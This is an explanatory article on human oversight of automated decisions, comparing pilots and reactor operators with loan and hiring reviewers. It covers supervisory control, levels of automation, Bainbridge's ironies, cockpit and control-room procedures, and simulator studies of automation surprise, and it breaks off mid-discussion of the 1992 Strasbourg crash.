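# Human oversight of automated decisions in aviation, nuclear power, credit and hiring

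## What it means for a person to oversee an automated decision

Human oversight of automated decisions means putting a person in charge of watching what a machine does, with some power to stop it, correct it or undo its effects. The overseer is a pilot in aviation, a reactor operator in a nuclear power station, a loan officer in a bank and a recruiter in a hiring department. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention. It judges oversight by whether harm from the system becomes less likely or less severe, so a person can read every screen and still not provide effective oversight.

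For example, the crew of an airliner descending at night on autopilot set the altitude at which the aircraft should level off, then watch the altimeter, the speed and the display of the autopilot's mode. The mode determines how the autopilot responds to a given input, and pilots sometimes misread it. If the aircraft descends below the chosen altitude, either pilot can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand, but they may have less than a minute to notice and act.

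A bank reviewer, for example, might open a car loan application that a scoring system declined that morning. The file contains a score, three stated reasons for the refusal and a letter from the applicant asking for a second look. The reviewer can spend twenty minutes on it, though thirty more files are waiting. If the refusal stands, the reviewer will never learn whether the applicant would have repaid.

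Both people oversee a machine, and the definition from Gaube and colleagues covers time-critical control as well as slower, deliberative decisions. But decades of research on oversight come from cockpits and control rooms, and how much of it applies at the bank is an open question.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system takes in information, acts, and takes in the results. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only if a person approves its proposal. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts without anyone approving its proposals or watching to intervene. The terms are common in writing on weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on the US Department of Defense, cites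 Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition of human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command".

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the same terms differently, to describe a person's state at a given moment. Merat and colleagues (2019) define in, on and out of the loop for drivers by whether the driver is physically controlling the car and how closely the driver is monitoring the situation. A pilot whose attention has wandered is out of the loop in this sense, even though the airline's procedures still place that pilot on it. The two senses are easy to confuse, which makes procedures look more effective than they are, because an organisation can require a person to approve a decision without ensuring that the person is paying attention.

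The term "human in the loop" is imprecise even as a description of procedures. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that it covers several technically different set-ups. These often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and the paper warns against making that person the scapegoat. Statutes also have their own definitions of human involvement. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), an article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, concludes that lawmakers should regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of carelessly inserting a person into it.

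### The overseer's four tasks

An overseer may have to watch, receive escalations, override and reverse. These are separate jobs, and plenty of posts include only some of them.

Watching a system means comparing what it does with what it ought to do, in one case or across many. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers study results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. A loan reviewer with one file open cannot see that the system treats two groups of applicants differently, but someone with a year of files might.

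In an escalation, a case or control passes from the machine to a person, or from one person to a more senior one. The overseer who receives it does not choose when this happens.

Overriding means acting against the machine's output or stopping its action. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives the simple example of a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button while the doors are closing.

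Reversal means undoing a decision or action after it has taken effect. If a bank refuses a car loan and then grants it a week later, it has reversed the refusal, but the applicant may have lost the car in the meantime. A crew that climbs back to the correct altitude has corrected the flight path, but the aircraft has already flown through the airspace below.

People can have formal authority to override an automated decision without being free to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support, and client advisers had formal authority to override it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the advisers had excessive workloads, too little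 training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to use the power, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers clearly lacked real freedom to use their power, and the EDPS's account suggests they may also have lacked access to the relevant information.

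### Supervisory control

The engineering theory behind the on-the-loop arrangement is supervisory control, which Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did much to develop. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, where a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates work out the details and report back in summary. In Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition, a person sets the initial conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer that itself closes the control loop. The computer measures, acts and measures again without needing a new command each time. A broader definition also includes computers that only condense data for display, or that turn a command into detailed actions without responding to new information.

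The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Supervisors make small adjustments almost continuously while monitoring, but use what they have learned to revise plans only at long intervals. One supervisor may look after many automatic subsystems and cannot be aware of everything that happens in them, so they depend on the machine to select the information that matters, including signs that the machine itself is failing.

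An autopilot fits the strict definition of supervisory control, but a credit score on a loan officer's screen is only a decision aid. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, separates supervisory control from decision aids, which answer questions and advise a person who then acts. His examples of decision aids include medical diagnosis and geological prospecting. If the lender uses the score to decline applications automatically, while staff adjust the cut-off and review unusual cases, the arrangement is much closer to supervisory control. The fifth step, learning, is still weak because a wrongly declined applicant leaves no repayment record to learn from, whereas an aircraft that misses its altitude shows the error on the altimeter.

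### Stages and levels of automation

In the 1970s, Sheridan listed ten levels of how much a machine takes over from a person, which Dekker and Woods (1999) reprint in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. At level 1 the person does everything. The machine offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if its own program determines that it should. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

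A single level of automation describes many systems badly, because a machine can take all the measurements while a person makes every choice. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and gave each stage its own level. Four familiar systems are rated roughly as follows, though their owners can configure most of them differently.

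| System | Gathering information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot in a descent | High: sensors supply altitude, speed and position | High: computers calculate the gap between actual and target path | Shared: the crew choose target and mode, the autopilot selects the manoeuvre | High: it moves the control surfaces |
| Reactor trip system (automatic emergency shutdown) | High: sensors measure pressure, temperature and neutron levels | High, but simple: it compares readings with fixed limits | High: crossing a limit triggers the shutdown without anyone's consent | High: control rods enter the core |
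| Credit score | High: software retrieves the applicant's credit record | High: a model turns the record into an estimate of default risk | Low if a loan officer decides, high if the lender attaches an automatic cut-off | Low or high, depending on the same choice |
| CV ranker | Medium: software extracts details from what applicants send | High: a model orders applicants by estimated fit | Medium: it narrows the field | Low: a recruiter sends the invitations |

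Sheridan and Hennessy add that a reactor's automatic safeguards respond only to extreme abnormalities. The operators must take the follow-up actions, and they manage less threatening failures by themselves.

The CV ranker's modest rating, given because it only narrows the selection, slightly understates its role. If 400 people apply and the recruiter has time to read only the top 20 applications, the ranker has in effect rejected the other 380 people without anyone reading their applications.

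The scheme describes a design better than it predicts what people will do with it. Dekker and Woods point out that the ten levels do not specify how a person should decide when to step in or back off. Jamieson and Skraaning accept the criticism that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want research to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real operating environments face.

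### Waiting for consent, or acting unless stopped

Levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's list differ in what happens when the overseer does nothing. Under management by consent (level 5, human in the loop), the system acts only if the overseer approves, whereas under management by exception (level 6 and upwards, human on the loop), it goes ahead if the overseer does not respond.

Requiring a person's consent before automation acts is safer when that person is absent or asleep, but it protects only against errors the person notices, and a busy overseer can miss them. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each scenario, either the instruction contained incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots often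 failed to detect these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the action. They did worst when the automation had misapplied the instruction, particularly when it did more than they expected. Rarity within the experiment cannot explain the misses, because every scenario contained a conflict.

Dekker and Woods trace management by exception to writers on factory management such as Frederick Taylor, who recommended in 1911 that an assistant go through the reports first and point out the exceptions to the manager. They studied a proposed air traffic control system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only when necessary. Working controllers, pilots and dispatchers learned the proposed rules and then had to resolve invented incidents together. Intervening early was hard to justify and added to the controllers' workload, but waiting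 meant taking over a situation that was already getting worse. Having a computer flag exceptions does not remove the problem, because someone has to set its threshold, and Dekker and Woods found that such thresholds typically trigger too early or too late. Because the system did not yet exist, the study can show what kind of difficulty to expect but not how often it would arise.

They also distinguish anomalies from exceptions, which a flag tends to merge. An anomaly is a departure from normal in the process. An exception, in their sense, is a judgement that whoever is handling the situation is not handling it well. In lending, an irregular income is an anomaly that software can easily find. An exception would be an applicant whom the model is about to misjudge, even though their file may look ordinary.

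### Bainbridge's ironies

The arrangements described so far all assume that a person is able to step in. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the EDPS still quotes at length, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to undermine that assumption. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, many of them hard.

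Automation also takes away the practice that those tasks require. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time can end up performing like a novice. The operator then has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. Operators who only watch also know less about the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a person who must take over suddenly has no time to do this. Calling a more senior colleague does not solve the problem if the colleague is equally out of practice.

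Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Keeping a log doesn't guarantee attention either, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

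Bainbridge's most serious irony is that an organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", because it is unclear what the operator's verdict is worth if human judgement was inadequate for the task.

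In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge proposed remedies that depended on how quickly a failure develops. If shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. If the process allows several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening and shut it down manually. Failures that develop within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. An aircraft cannot be shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

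Bainbridge argued from existing studies and ran no experiment of her own. Some of her argument does not fit the loan office, where a reviewer works through one file after another and does not have to watch a quiet display or bring an unstable process under control. The irony about checking fits very well, because a lender adopts a score because it predicts default better than the staff do, then relies on the staff to find its mistakes. Reviewers may also lose practice if the system settles every easy application and they see only the hard ones.

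### Where the settings differ

Six variables bear on whether an overseer in a cockpit, a control room, a bank or a hiring department can do the job.

- Time available is the interval between the first moment at which the overseer could detect a problem and the last moment at which acting would still prevent the harm.
- Expertise is the ability to do the task without the machine, together with knowledge of how the machine tends to fail.
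- Feedback on past decisions is how often, how soon and how reliably the overseer learns whether an earlier approval or override was right.
- Reversibility is how completely someone can undo a decision once it has taken effect, at what cost, and for how long that remains possible.
- The number of cases per overseer is the count of systems that one person watches at once, or of files that one person gets through in a shift.
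- Who bears the harm is the question of whether a mistake falls on the overseer, on the overseer's employer or on someone else. Pilots are aboard the aircraft they oversee, while a loan reviewer may never meet the applicant.

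## How pilots and reactor operators supervise automation

An airline crew oversees one aircraft, and a control-room crew usually oversees one reactor. Both crews have trained for years, and designers and regulators in both fields have decided in advance which jobs belong to people and which happen too fast for people to handle. Pilots direct the automation from minute to minute, whereas the system that shuts down a reactor acts without waiting for its operators.

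### The layers of cockpit automation

Automation on a modern airliner comes in layers. The flight management system (FMS) is the computer that holds the flight plan. Before departure, the crew load the route and enter the aircraft's weight, cruising altitude and forecast winds. The FMS uses these to calculate a path, the speed for each part of it and the point where the descent should begin.

The flight director turns a target into steering cues on the pilots' displays, and the autopilot moves the controls to follow the same guidance. Autothrust, which Boeing calls autothrottle, sets engine power. The crew can let the flight management system (FMS) supply the targets, or they can set a heading, speed, altitude or rate of descent themselves on a panel below the windscreen.

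Fly-by-wire aircraft have a further layer of automation, in which computers carry the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces according to rules called flight control laws. In normal law, an Airbus limits the bank angle and keeps the wing from stalling, however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick. These limits still apply after the pilot disconnects the autopilot, but some disappear when sensors fail, as happened on Air France 447 in 2009.

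The flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of each pilot's main display, lists the modes now controlling thrust, direction and vertical path, along with any mode armed to take over later. The switches on the panel show only what a pilot asked for, which can differ from what the automation is doing because some modes change without anyone touching a switch.

Pilots also have to know what each combination of modes does. In some, the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, while in others the engines control speed and the nose controls the path. *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recommends that airlines teach this distinction. The FAA also advises airlines against describing cockpit automation as a single scale of levels, except for "everything on" and "everything off", because pilots select features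 independently and in many combinations. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had a similar reason for giving each stage of a task its own level of automation.

### How two pilots divide the work

At any moment one pilot is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, and the FAA counts that pilot as flying even when the autopilot is on. Before doing anything distracting, the pilot flying should hand over control aloud and briefly summarize what the aircraft is doing. The pilot monitoring handles the radio and other tasks, keeps track of the aircraft's path and the air traffic controllers' instructions, and calls out any deviation.

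The FAA circular is guidance and doesn't have the force of law, but a separate regulation requires airlines to have monitoring procedures and train crews in them. The FAA wants pilots to stay in the loop by "mentally flying the aircraft" while the autopilot is flying. They should check the annunciator after every selection and again after every distraction. At some airlines, pilots confirm an entry in the flight management system with the other pilot, activate it, monitor the result and intervene if it is wrong.

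Callouts help both pilots share an understanding of what the automation is doing, but they take attention. The FAA reports that calling out every mode change works well until the workload rises, when crews sometimes stop making the calls. Some airlines therefore have pilots announce only unexpected changes, plus the expected ones in critical phases such as an abandoned landing. Other procedures can also distract pilots. One airline dropped a rule that required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet. The announcement had taken a pilot's attention away just when new altitude clearances and radio frequencies were likely.

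If the aircraft leaves its intended path, the pilot monitoring names the deviation, then suggests a correction, and takes the controls if the deviation continues. A common rule allows takeover after two challenges without a correction. Airlines put this in writing because the pilot monitoring may be the junior pilot, and an agreed rule makes it easier to take control from a captain.

The FAA bases all this on studies of accidents and incidents. These studies are good for finding where monitoring failed but much worse for estimating how often it works, because a deviation that a colleague quickly corrects seldom leads to an investigation.

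### One automated descent

Suppose an airliner with automation modes roughly like a Boeing's is cruising at 36,000 feet and will soon descend to 12,000.

Before descending, pilots check whether the starting point shown by the flight management system (FMS) is plausible. A three-degree path loses about 318 feet per nautical mile, so descending 24,000 feet takes about 75 miles. The pilots' rule of thumb, three miles for every thousand feet, gives 72. If the FMS shows 80 miles, the difference could easily be extra distance for slowing down. If it shows 50, someone has probably entered a wrong altitude or wind. The FAA recommends such rough checks and, when time is short, suggests switching to a simpler, more conservative plan instead of looking for the source of the error.

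The controller clears the flight to descend to 12,000 feet. The pilot monitoring reads the instruction back, the pilot flying sets 12,000 on the panel, and both confirm the number. The aircraft stays at its cruising altitude for now, with the descent mode armed.

At the top of descent, the autothrottle reduces the engines to idle and the autopilot lowers the nose to follow the calculated path. The pilot flying reads the new modes from the annunciator. The pilot monitoring checks that the aircraft is descending accordingly, at about 2,200 feet a minute if the ground speed is 420 knots.

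If a tailwind is stronger than forecast during descent, the autopilot lowers the nose further to keep the aircraft on its path, and the speed rises. Because the engines are already at idle, the automation can't slow the aircraft without leaving the path. The pilot flying has to extend the speedbrakes, panels on the wing that add drag, and the pilot monitoring calls out the speed if it nears the limit.

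If the aircraft instead drifts off the descent path, the pilot flying can switch to vertical speed mode, in which the autopilot holds whatever rate of descent the pilot sets and the autothrottle controls speed. The pilots then have to watch the flight plan's altitude limits themselves, because this mode does not apply them and the aircraft will level off only at the altitude set on the panel.

An aircraft is descending on autopilot to level off at 12,000 feet. At 13,000 feet the pilot monitoring calls "one thousand to go". At a descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft will reach 12,000 feet in 40 seconds. The annunciator should change to an altitude capture mode and the descent should slow. If neither has happened with 300 feet left, the crew have about 12 seconds, and the pilot flying should disconnect the autopilot and level off by hand. Two spoken challenges could use up most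 of that time, so the pilot monitoring has to speak as soon as the capture mode fails to appear.

Only some surprises call for disconnecting the automation. In one FAA example, a pilot expects a level right turn, but the aircraft rolls left, pitches up and adds power. The pilot disengages everything at once and flies by hand. In another, an aircraft sinks slightly below its approach path, and the automation switches to guidance for escaping wind shear, a sudden change in wind. The pilot leaves the equipment alone. To tell the two cases apart, the pilot must already know what the automation should be doing.

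Pilots who take over from automation must also be able to fly without it. On average, airline pilots fly manually for only a small part of each flight, usually take-off and landing, and the FAA links faded manual skills to accidents and incidents. Bainbridge made the same point about lost practice decades earlier. The FAA encourages airlines to let crews fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions allow, but discourages quotas of manual hours that have no scientific basis. It also warns that the familiar exercises in simulator checks may show little beyond skill at those exercises, and recommends adding unexpected ones.

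### Flying with fewer pilots

Much of this supervision depends on a second person, so manufacturers' interest in removing one has become a test of what that person contributes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires two pilots at the controls for commercial flights in all turbojets and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Industry has proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested.

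An EASA-managed research project studied flying with one pilot at the controls and concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that it would be as safe as flying with two. EASA lists five areas of concern: detecting that a lone pilot has become incapacitated, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks, and physiological needs such as going to the toilet. Only the loss of cross-checks concerns the supervision of automation. Most of the others arise from the human overseer's physical limits, which levels-of-automation schemes leave out.

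EASA dropped the concept from its strategic priorities in November 2025, according to its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025). The agency first wants evidence that advanced cockpit technology helps in ordinary two-pilot flying. However, the 2026 edition of its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Volume II* lists rulemaking for these "smart cockpits" as on hold. Work on rules for artificial intelligence in aviation continues separately, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

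The headline of AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) overstates EASA's finding. EASA found too little evidence that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two, but it did not show that it is less safe. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, makes the stronger claim that automation cannot replace the second pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, but on the current evidence both positions support requiring two pilots.

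US regulators have moved in the same direction with some smaller jets. The FAA has ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation 500-series aircraft, a change affecting about 1,250 of them (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

### How a reactor shuts itself down

A nuclear plant's protection system detects conditions that could damage the reactor's fuel or its cooling system. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, sensors measure neutron levels, coolant temperature, pressure and flow, and the water level in the steam generators. Every important quantity usually has four separate channels, each with its own sensors and electronics.

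Each channel compares its reading with a setpoint, the value at which it votes for shutdown. Engineers place the setpoint short of the limit that the safety analysis assumes, to allow for instrument error and delay. In many Westinghouse-designed plants, the channels vote for shutdown at 109 per cent of full power, while the analysis assumes that shutdown may start as late as 118 per cent.

Automatic shutdown usually requires at least two of four channels to signal an emergency, a compromise between missing a real emergency and shutting down a healthy reactor. Suppose that each channel has a 1 per cent chance of failing to signal a real emergency and a 1 per cent chance of signalling a false one, and that the channels fail independently. The system then misses a real emergency only if at least three channels fail to signal it, which has a probability of 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about four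 in a million.

| Rule for tripping | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance of tripping without cause |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One out of four | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 25 |
| Two out of four | About 4 in a million | About 6 in 10,000 |
| Three out of four | About 6 in 10,000 | About 4 in a million |

The two-out-of-four rule also lets technicians take a channel out of service for testing while leaving a working two-out-of-three system. Its reliability depends on the channels failing independently. If a technician miscalibrates all four in the same way, or if all four run the same faulty software, they can fail together. US regulations therefore require pressurised water reactors to have separate equipment that can stop the turbine and start emergency feedwater even if the trip system fails.

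When enough channels agree, the system opens circuit breakers and cuts the current to the magnets that hold the control rods above the core. The rods fall in within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. A power failure also releases the rods. Operators can trip the reactor by pressing a button, but the automatic shutdown does not require them to act.

### What is left to the operators

After a reactor trips, radioactive products in the fuel keep releasing heat, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of full power. A reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts still produces roughly 200 megawatts of heat just after the trip and around 40 an hour later. Pumps and valves must operate to remove this heat. Many do so automatically, but the crew have to make sure that they have and manage the plant from there.

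In a Westinghouse-type plant, the crew perform the first checks from memory. They check that the rods are at the bottom, the trip breakers are open and the neutron level is falling. They then check that the turbine has stopped, that the emergency electrical circuits have power, and whether emergency cooling has started and the plant needs it. The written procedure lists the expected response in one column and what to do if it is missing in the other. If the rods have not gone in, operators press the manual trip. If that fails too, they drive the rods in and add boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water.

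Older emergency procedures required operators to identify the accident before choosing instructions, so a wrong guess led them to follow the wrong procedure. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the industry moved to symptom-based procedures, which start from measurements. For example, if there is radiation in a steam line and the water level is rising in one steam generator, the crew uses the procedure for a broken tube. High pressure and radiation in the containment building point to a leak of reactor coolant.

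Alongside these, someone repeatedly checks six safety functions: keeping the chain reaction stopped, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, protecting the reactor vessel, protecting the containment building, and keeping enough water in the system. Each gets a colour, from green to red. If one is red, the crew follows a procedure to restore that function whatever they think caused the problem, so they can still protect the core even if their diagnosis is wrong.

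Operators still have to think when they follow procedures. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994), Roth, Mumaw and Lewis watched professional crews handle simulated accidents that the procedures did not fully fit. The crews had to work out for themselves what was wrong and judge whether the written steps suited it. The study is some evidence against treating operators as people who merely read out instructions, although its scenarios were chosen to be hard.

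### The control-room crew

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift for a single operating reactor, all individually licensed. While the reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and a licensed person must be at the controls. In an emergency, one senior operator typically reads the procedure aloud and directs the others. One operator handles the reactor and another handles the turbine and steam systems, and each repeats instructions before acting on them. The shift manager monitors the overall situation and communicates with people outside the control room.

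US plants also have a shift technical adviser, a role the NRC introduced after Three Mile Island. The adviser has engineering training, and their job is to assess the plant independently while the rest of the crew operates the controls and follows procedures. In many plants the adviser checks the six safety functions. The NRC later allowed a suitably qualified senior operator to hold both roles, which saves a post but makes the assessment somewhat less independent.

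A reactor operator's licence covers a particular plant and lasts six years. Candidates typically train for at least 18 months, then take a written examination and an operating test that includes a simulator. The simulator reproduces the plant's own control room, so crews can practise accidents that few of them will ever see. Licensed operators repeat a requalification programme at least every two years and take an operating test every year. They must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep the licence active.

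### Time available and time required

Before a safety analysis can rely on an operator's action, the plant's owner must show that the operator will have enough time to take it. The NRC sets out the method in the human factors chapter of its Standard Review Plan, NUREG-0800. The time available starts at the first signal that action is necessary, and the time required covers noticing, diagnosing and acting. The time available must exceed the time required by a margin that allows for uncertainty and ordinary mistakes. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), is more generic and gives minimum times that designers must allow for operators to act.

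A reactor that is shut down may rely on boron in its cooling water to keep the chain reaction from restarting. A valve fault can let in pure water, which dilutes the boron. Tripping the reactor, which inserts the control rods, does little to help because the rods are already in. Some plants stop the flow of pure water automatically, and others rely on the operators to stop it.

Suppose that the system holds 240 cubic metres of well-mixed water and that 0.6 cubic metres of pure water enter each minute, displacing the same amount. The time for the boron to fall from concentration C₁ to C₂ is:

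t = (240 ÷ 0.6) × ln(C₁ ÷ C₂) = 400 × ln(C₁ ÷ C₂) minutes

The boron concentration starts at 2,000 parts per million, and the chain reaction could restart at 1,800. An alarm sounds at 1,900, when the neutron count has roughly doubled. Operators therefore have 400 × ln(1,900 ÷ 1,800), or 21.6 minutes, to act. This excludes the 20 minutes or so before the alarm, when nobody had a clear reason to act.

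The analysts estimate that operators need two minutes to notice and acknowledge the alarm, six to confirm the cause, and four to close the valves and check that the flow has stopped. That makes 12 minutes, and the analysts add a margin of five. They then test the estimate with six crews in a simulator, who take 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 14 minutes. The NRC's method requires that the crews' average time, here 10.7 minutes, not exceed the estimate of 12. It also requires that every crew's time plus the margin fit within the time available. All six crews meet this requirement, the slowest with a total of 19 minutes.

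The action passes, though NRC reviewers look more closely when the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes. If the flow of pure water doubles, the time available falls to 10.8 minutes and the plan fails, however good the operators are. That is also less than the 15 minutes that the NRC's review guidance for this accident expects between alarm and restart in most operating states. The owner would have to restrict the flow, set the alarm to sound earlier or install automatic valves.

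The simulator trial is the weakest part of the method. Crews in a simulator expect something to happen, so they may notice an alarm faster than a crew at four in the morning. A margin covers that difference only if someone has estimated it sensibly. Still, the method requires an organisation to state how long a person has to respond and to measure how long people take. The same exercise might have shown that the Polish employment advisers' power to override was largely unusable.

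### Staffing rules for new reactors

The NRC has now applied this reasoning to some new reactors, allowing lighter rules for operators if a plant's safety does not depend on them. In March 2026 it finalised a new licensing framework called Part 53, more than a year ahead of the deadline in a 2019 law, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The framework is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that the existing routes to a licence remain.

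Part 53 creates a category of "self-reliant-mitigation facilities". According to the law firm Perkins Coie, these are plants whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to handle the analyzed accidents. They may use "generally licensed reactor operators" instead of individually licensed ones. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes the effect as a reduced need for site-specific operator licensing in defined circumstances.

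Bainbridge would probably have approved of the automatic protection, but the soundness of the lighter rules depends on how complete the safety analysis's list of accidents is. Operators could still have to handle an accident missing from the list, and by then they may have had less training for it than their predecessors. The NRC is in effect accepting that the designers can show this is unlikely enough, and it will take years of operation to learn whether the designers were right.

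### What the two settings share

A pilot oversees one aircraft and a reactor operator usually oversees one reactor, so neither has to judge many unrelated cases in a single morning. At least one trained colleague watches the same instruments.

Pilots and reactor operators train for a long time and keep training after they qualify. Simulators, which have no obvious equivalent for loan officers, give them feedback that they mostly don't get in real work. An instructor can introduce a failure, watch what the crew do and tell them an hour later what they missed.

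Both industries also script many responses in advance. The pilot monitoring knows which words to use and when to take the controls, and the reactor operator knows what to check in the first minute after a trip. Scripts save time and give junior staff permission to act. They work less well when events do not match them or when hundreds of alarms sound at once.

Finally, neither industry relies on people to react faster than they can. A reactor trip takes seconds, and flight control laws can limit a dangerous movement before the pilot has understood it. After a trip, reactor operators have minutes or hours to act, provided cooling continues. An aircraft's crew still has to fly it after the automation intervenes, so they must stay ready to take over for the whole flight.

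## What automation surprise is and what causes it

Pilots who are ready to take over from automation still have to realise that they need to. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its overseer did not expect, or fails to do something its overseer did expect. Pilots often remember asking "What is it doing now?" or "How did I get into this mode?" Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, say the problem starts earlier, when what the crew think the automation will do first differs from what it is going to do. The aircraft can then fly normally for minutes. The surprise comes when it passes the point where it should have started to descend, or flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off.

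### What pilots failed to predict or notice

Nadine Sarter and David Woods collected pilots' accounts of automation surprises and watched pilots retrain for computerised cockpits. They used the difficulties they found to design a simulated flight, described in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993). Twenty airline pilots individually flew the hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had experience on the type and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and the other six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor played the co-pilot and the air traffic controller. In quiet moments, the experimenters asked each pilot what the automation would do next.

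Fewer than six pilots had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. They did much worse on unusual tasks. The experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle is still driving the engines towards take-off thrust, so if the pilot only pulls the thrust levers back, it pushes them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots described pulling back the levers, reversing thrust and braking, but left the autothrottle connected. The other four disconnected it at once, one of them only because he thought it was standard procedure.

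Only five pilots could name both of the main mode indications that should appear during the take-off run. Seven did not know any way to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's radio beams. Pilots would need to leave this mode quickly if a controller ordered a turn to avoid traffic. The experimenters also switched off the glideslope, the beam that gives vertical guidance to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the main display, where the only sign was that some symbols had disappeared.

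Sarter and Woods chose events they expected to cause trouble, and many of the results are answers to questions, not actions under pressure, so these numbers don't estimate how often real crews go wrong. The experiment is better evidence that experienced pilots have gaps in their knowledge that they are unaware of. "I never knew that I did not know this," one pilot said afterwards.

A second simulator study of the decade tested whether pilots would notice a wrong mode in flight. It followed the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew was suspected of commanding a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant to command a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. On the original A320 panel, both settings appeared in the same window as "-33", and a single button switched between them. At a ground speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree path loses about 850 feet a minute, so the wrong mode makes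 the descent roughly four times as steep.

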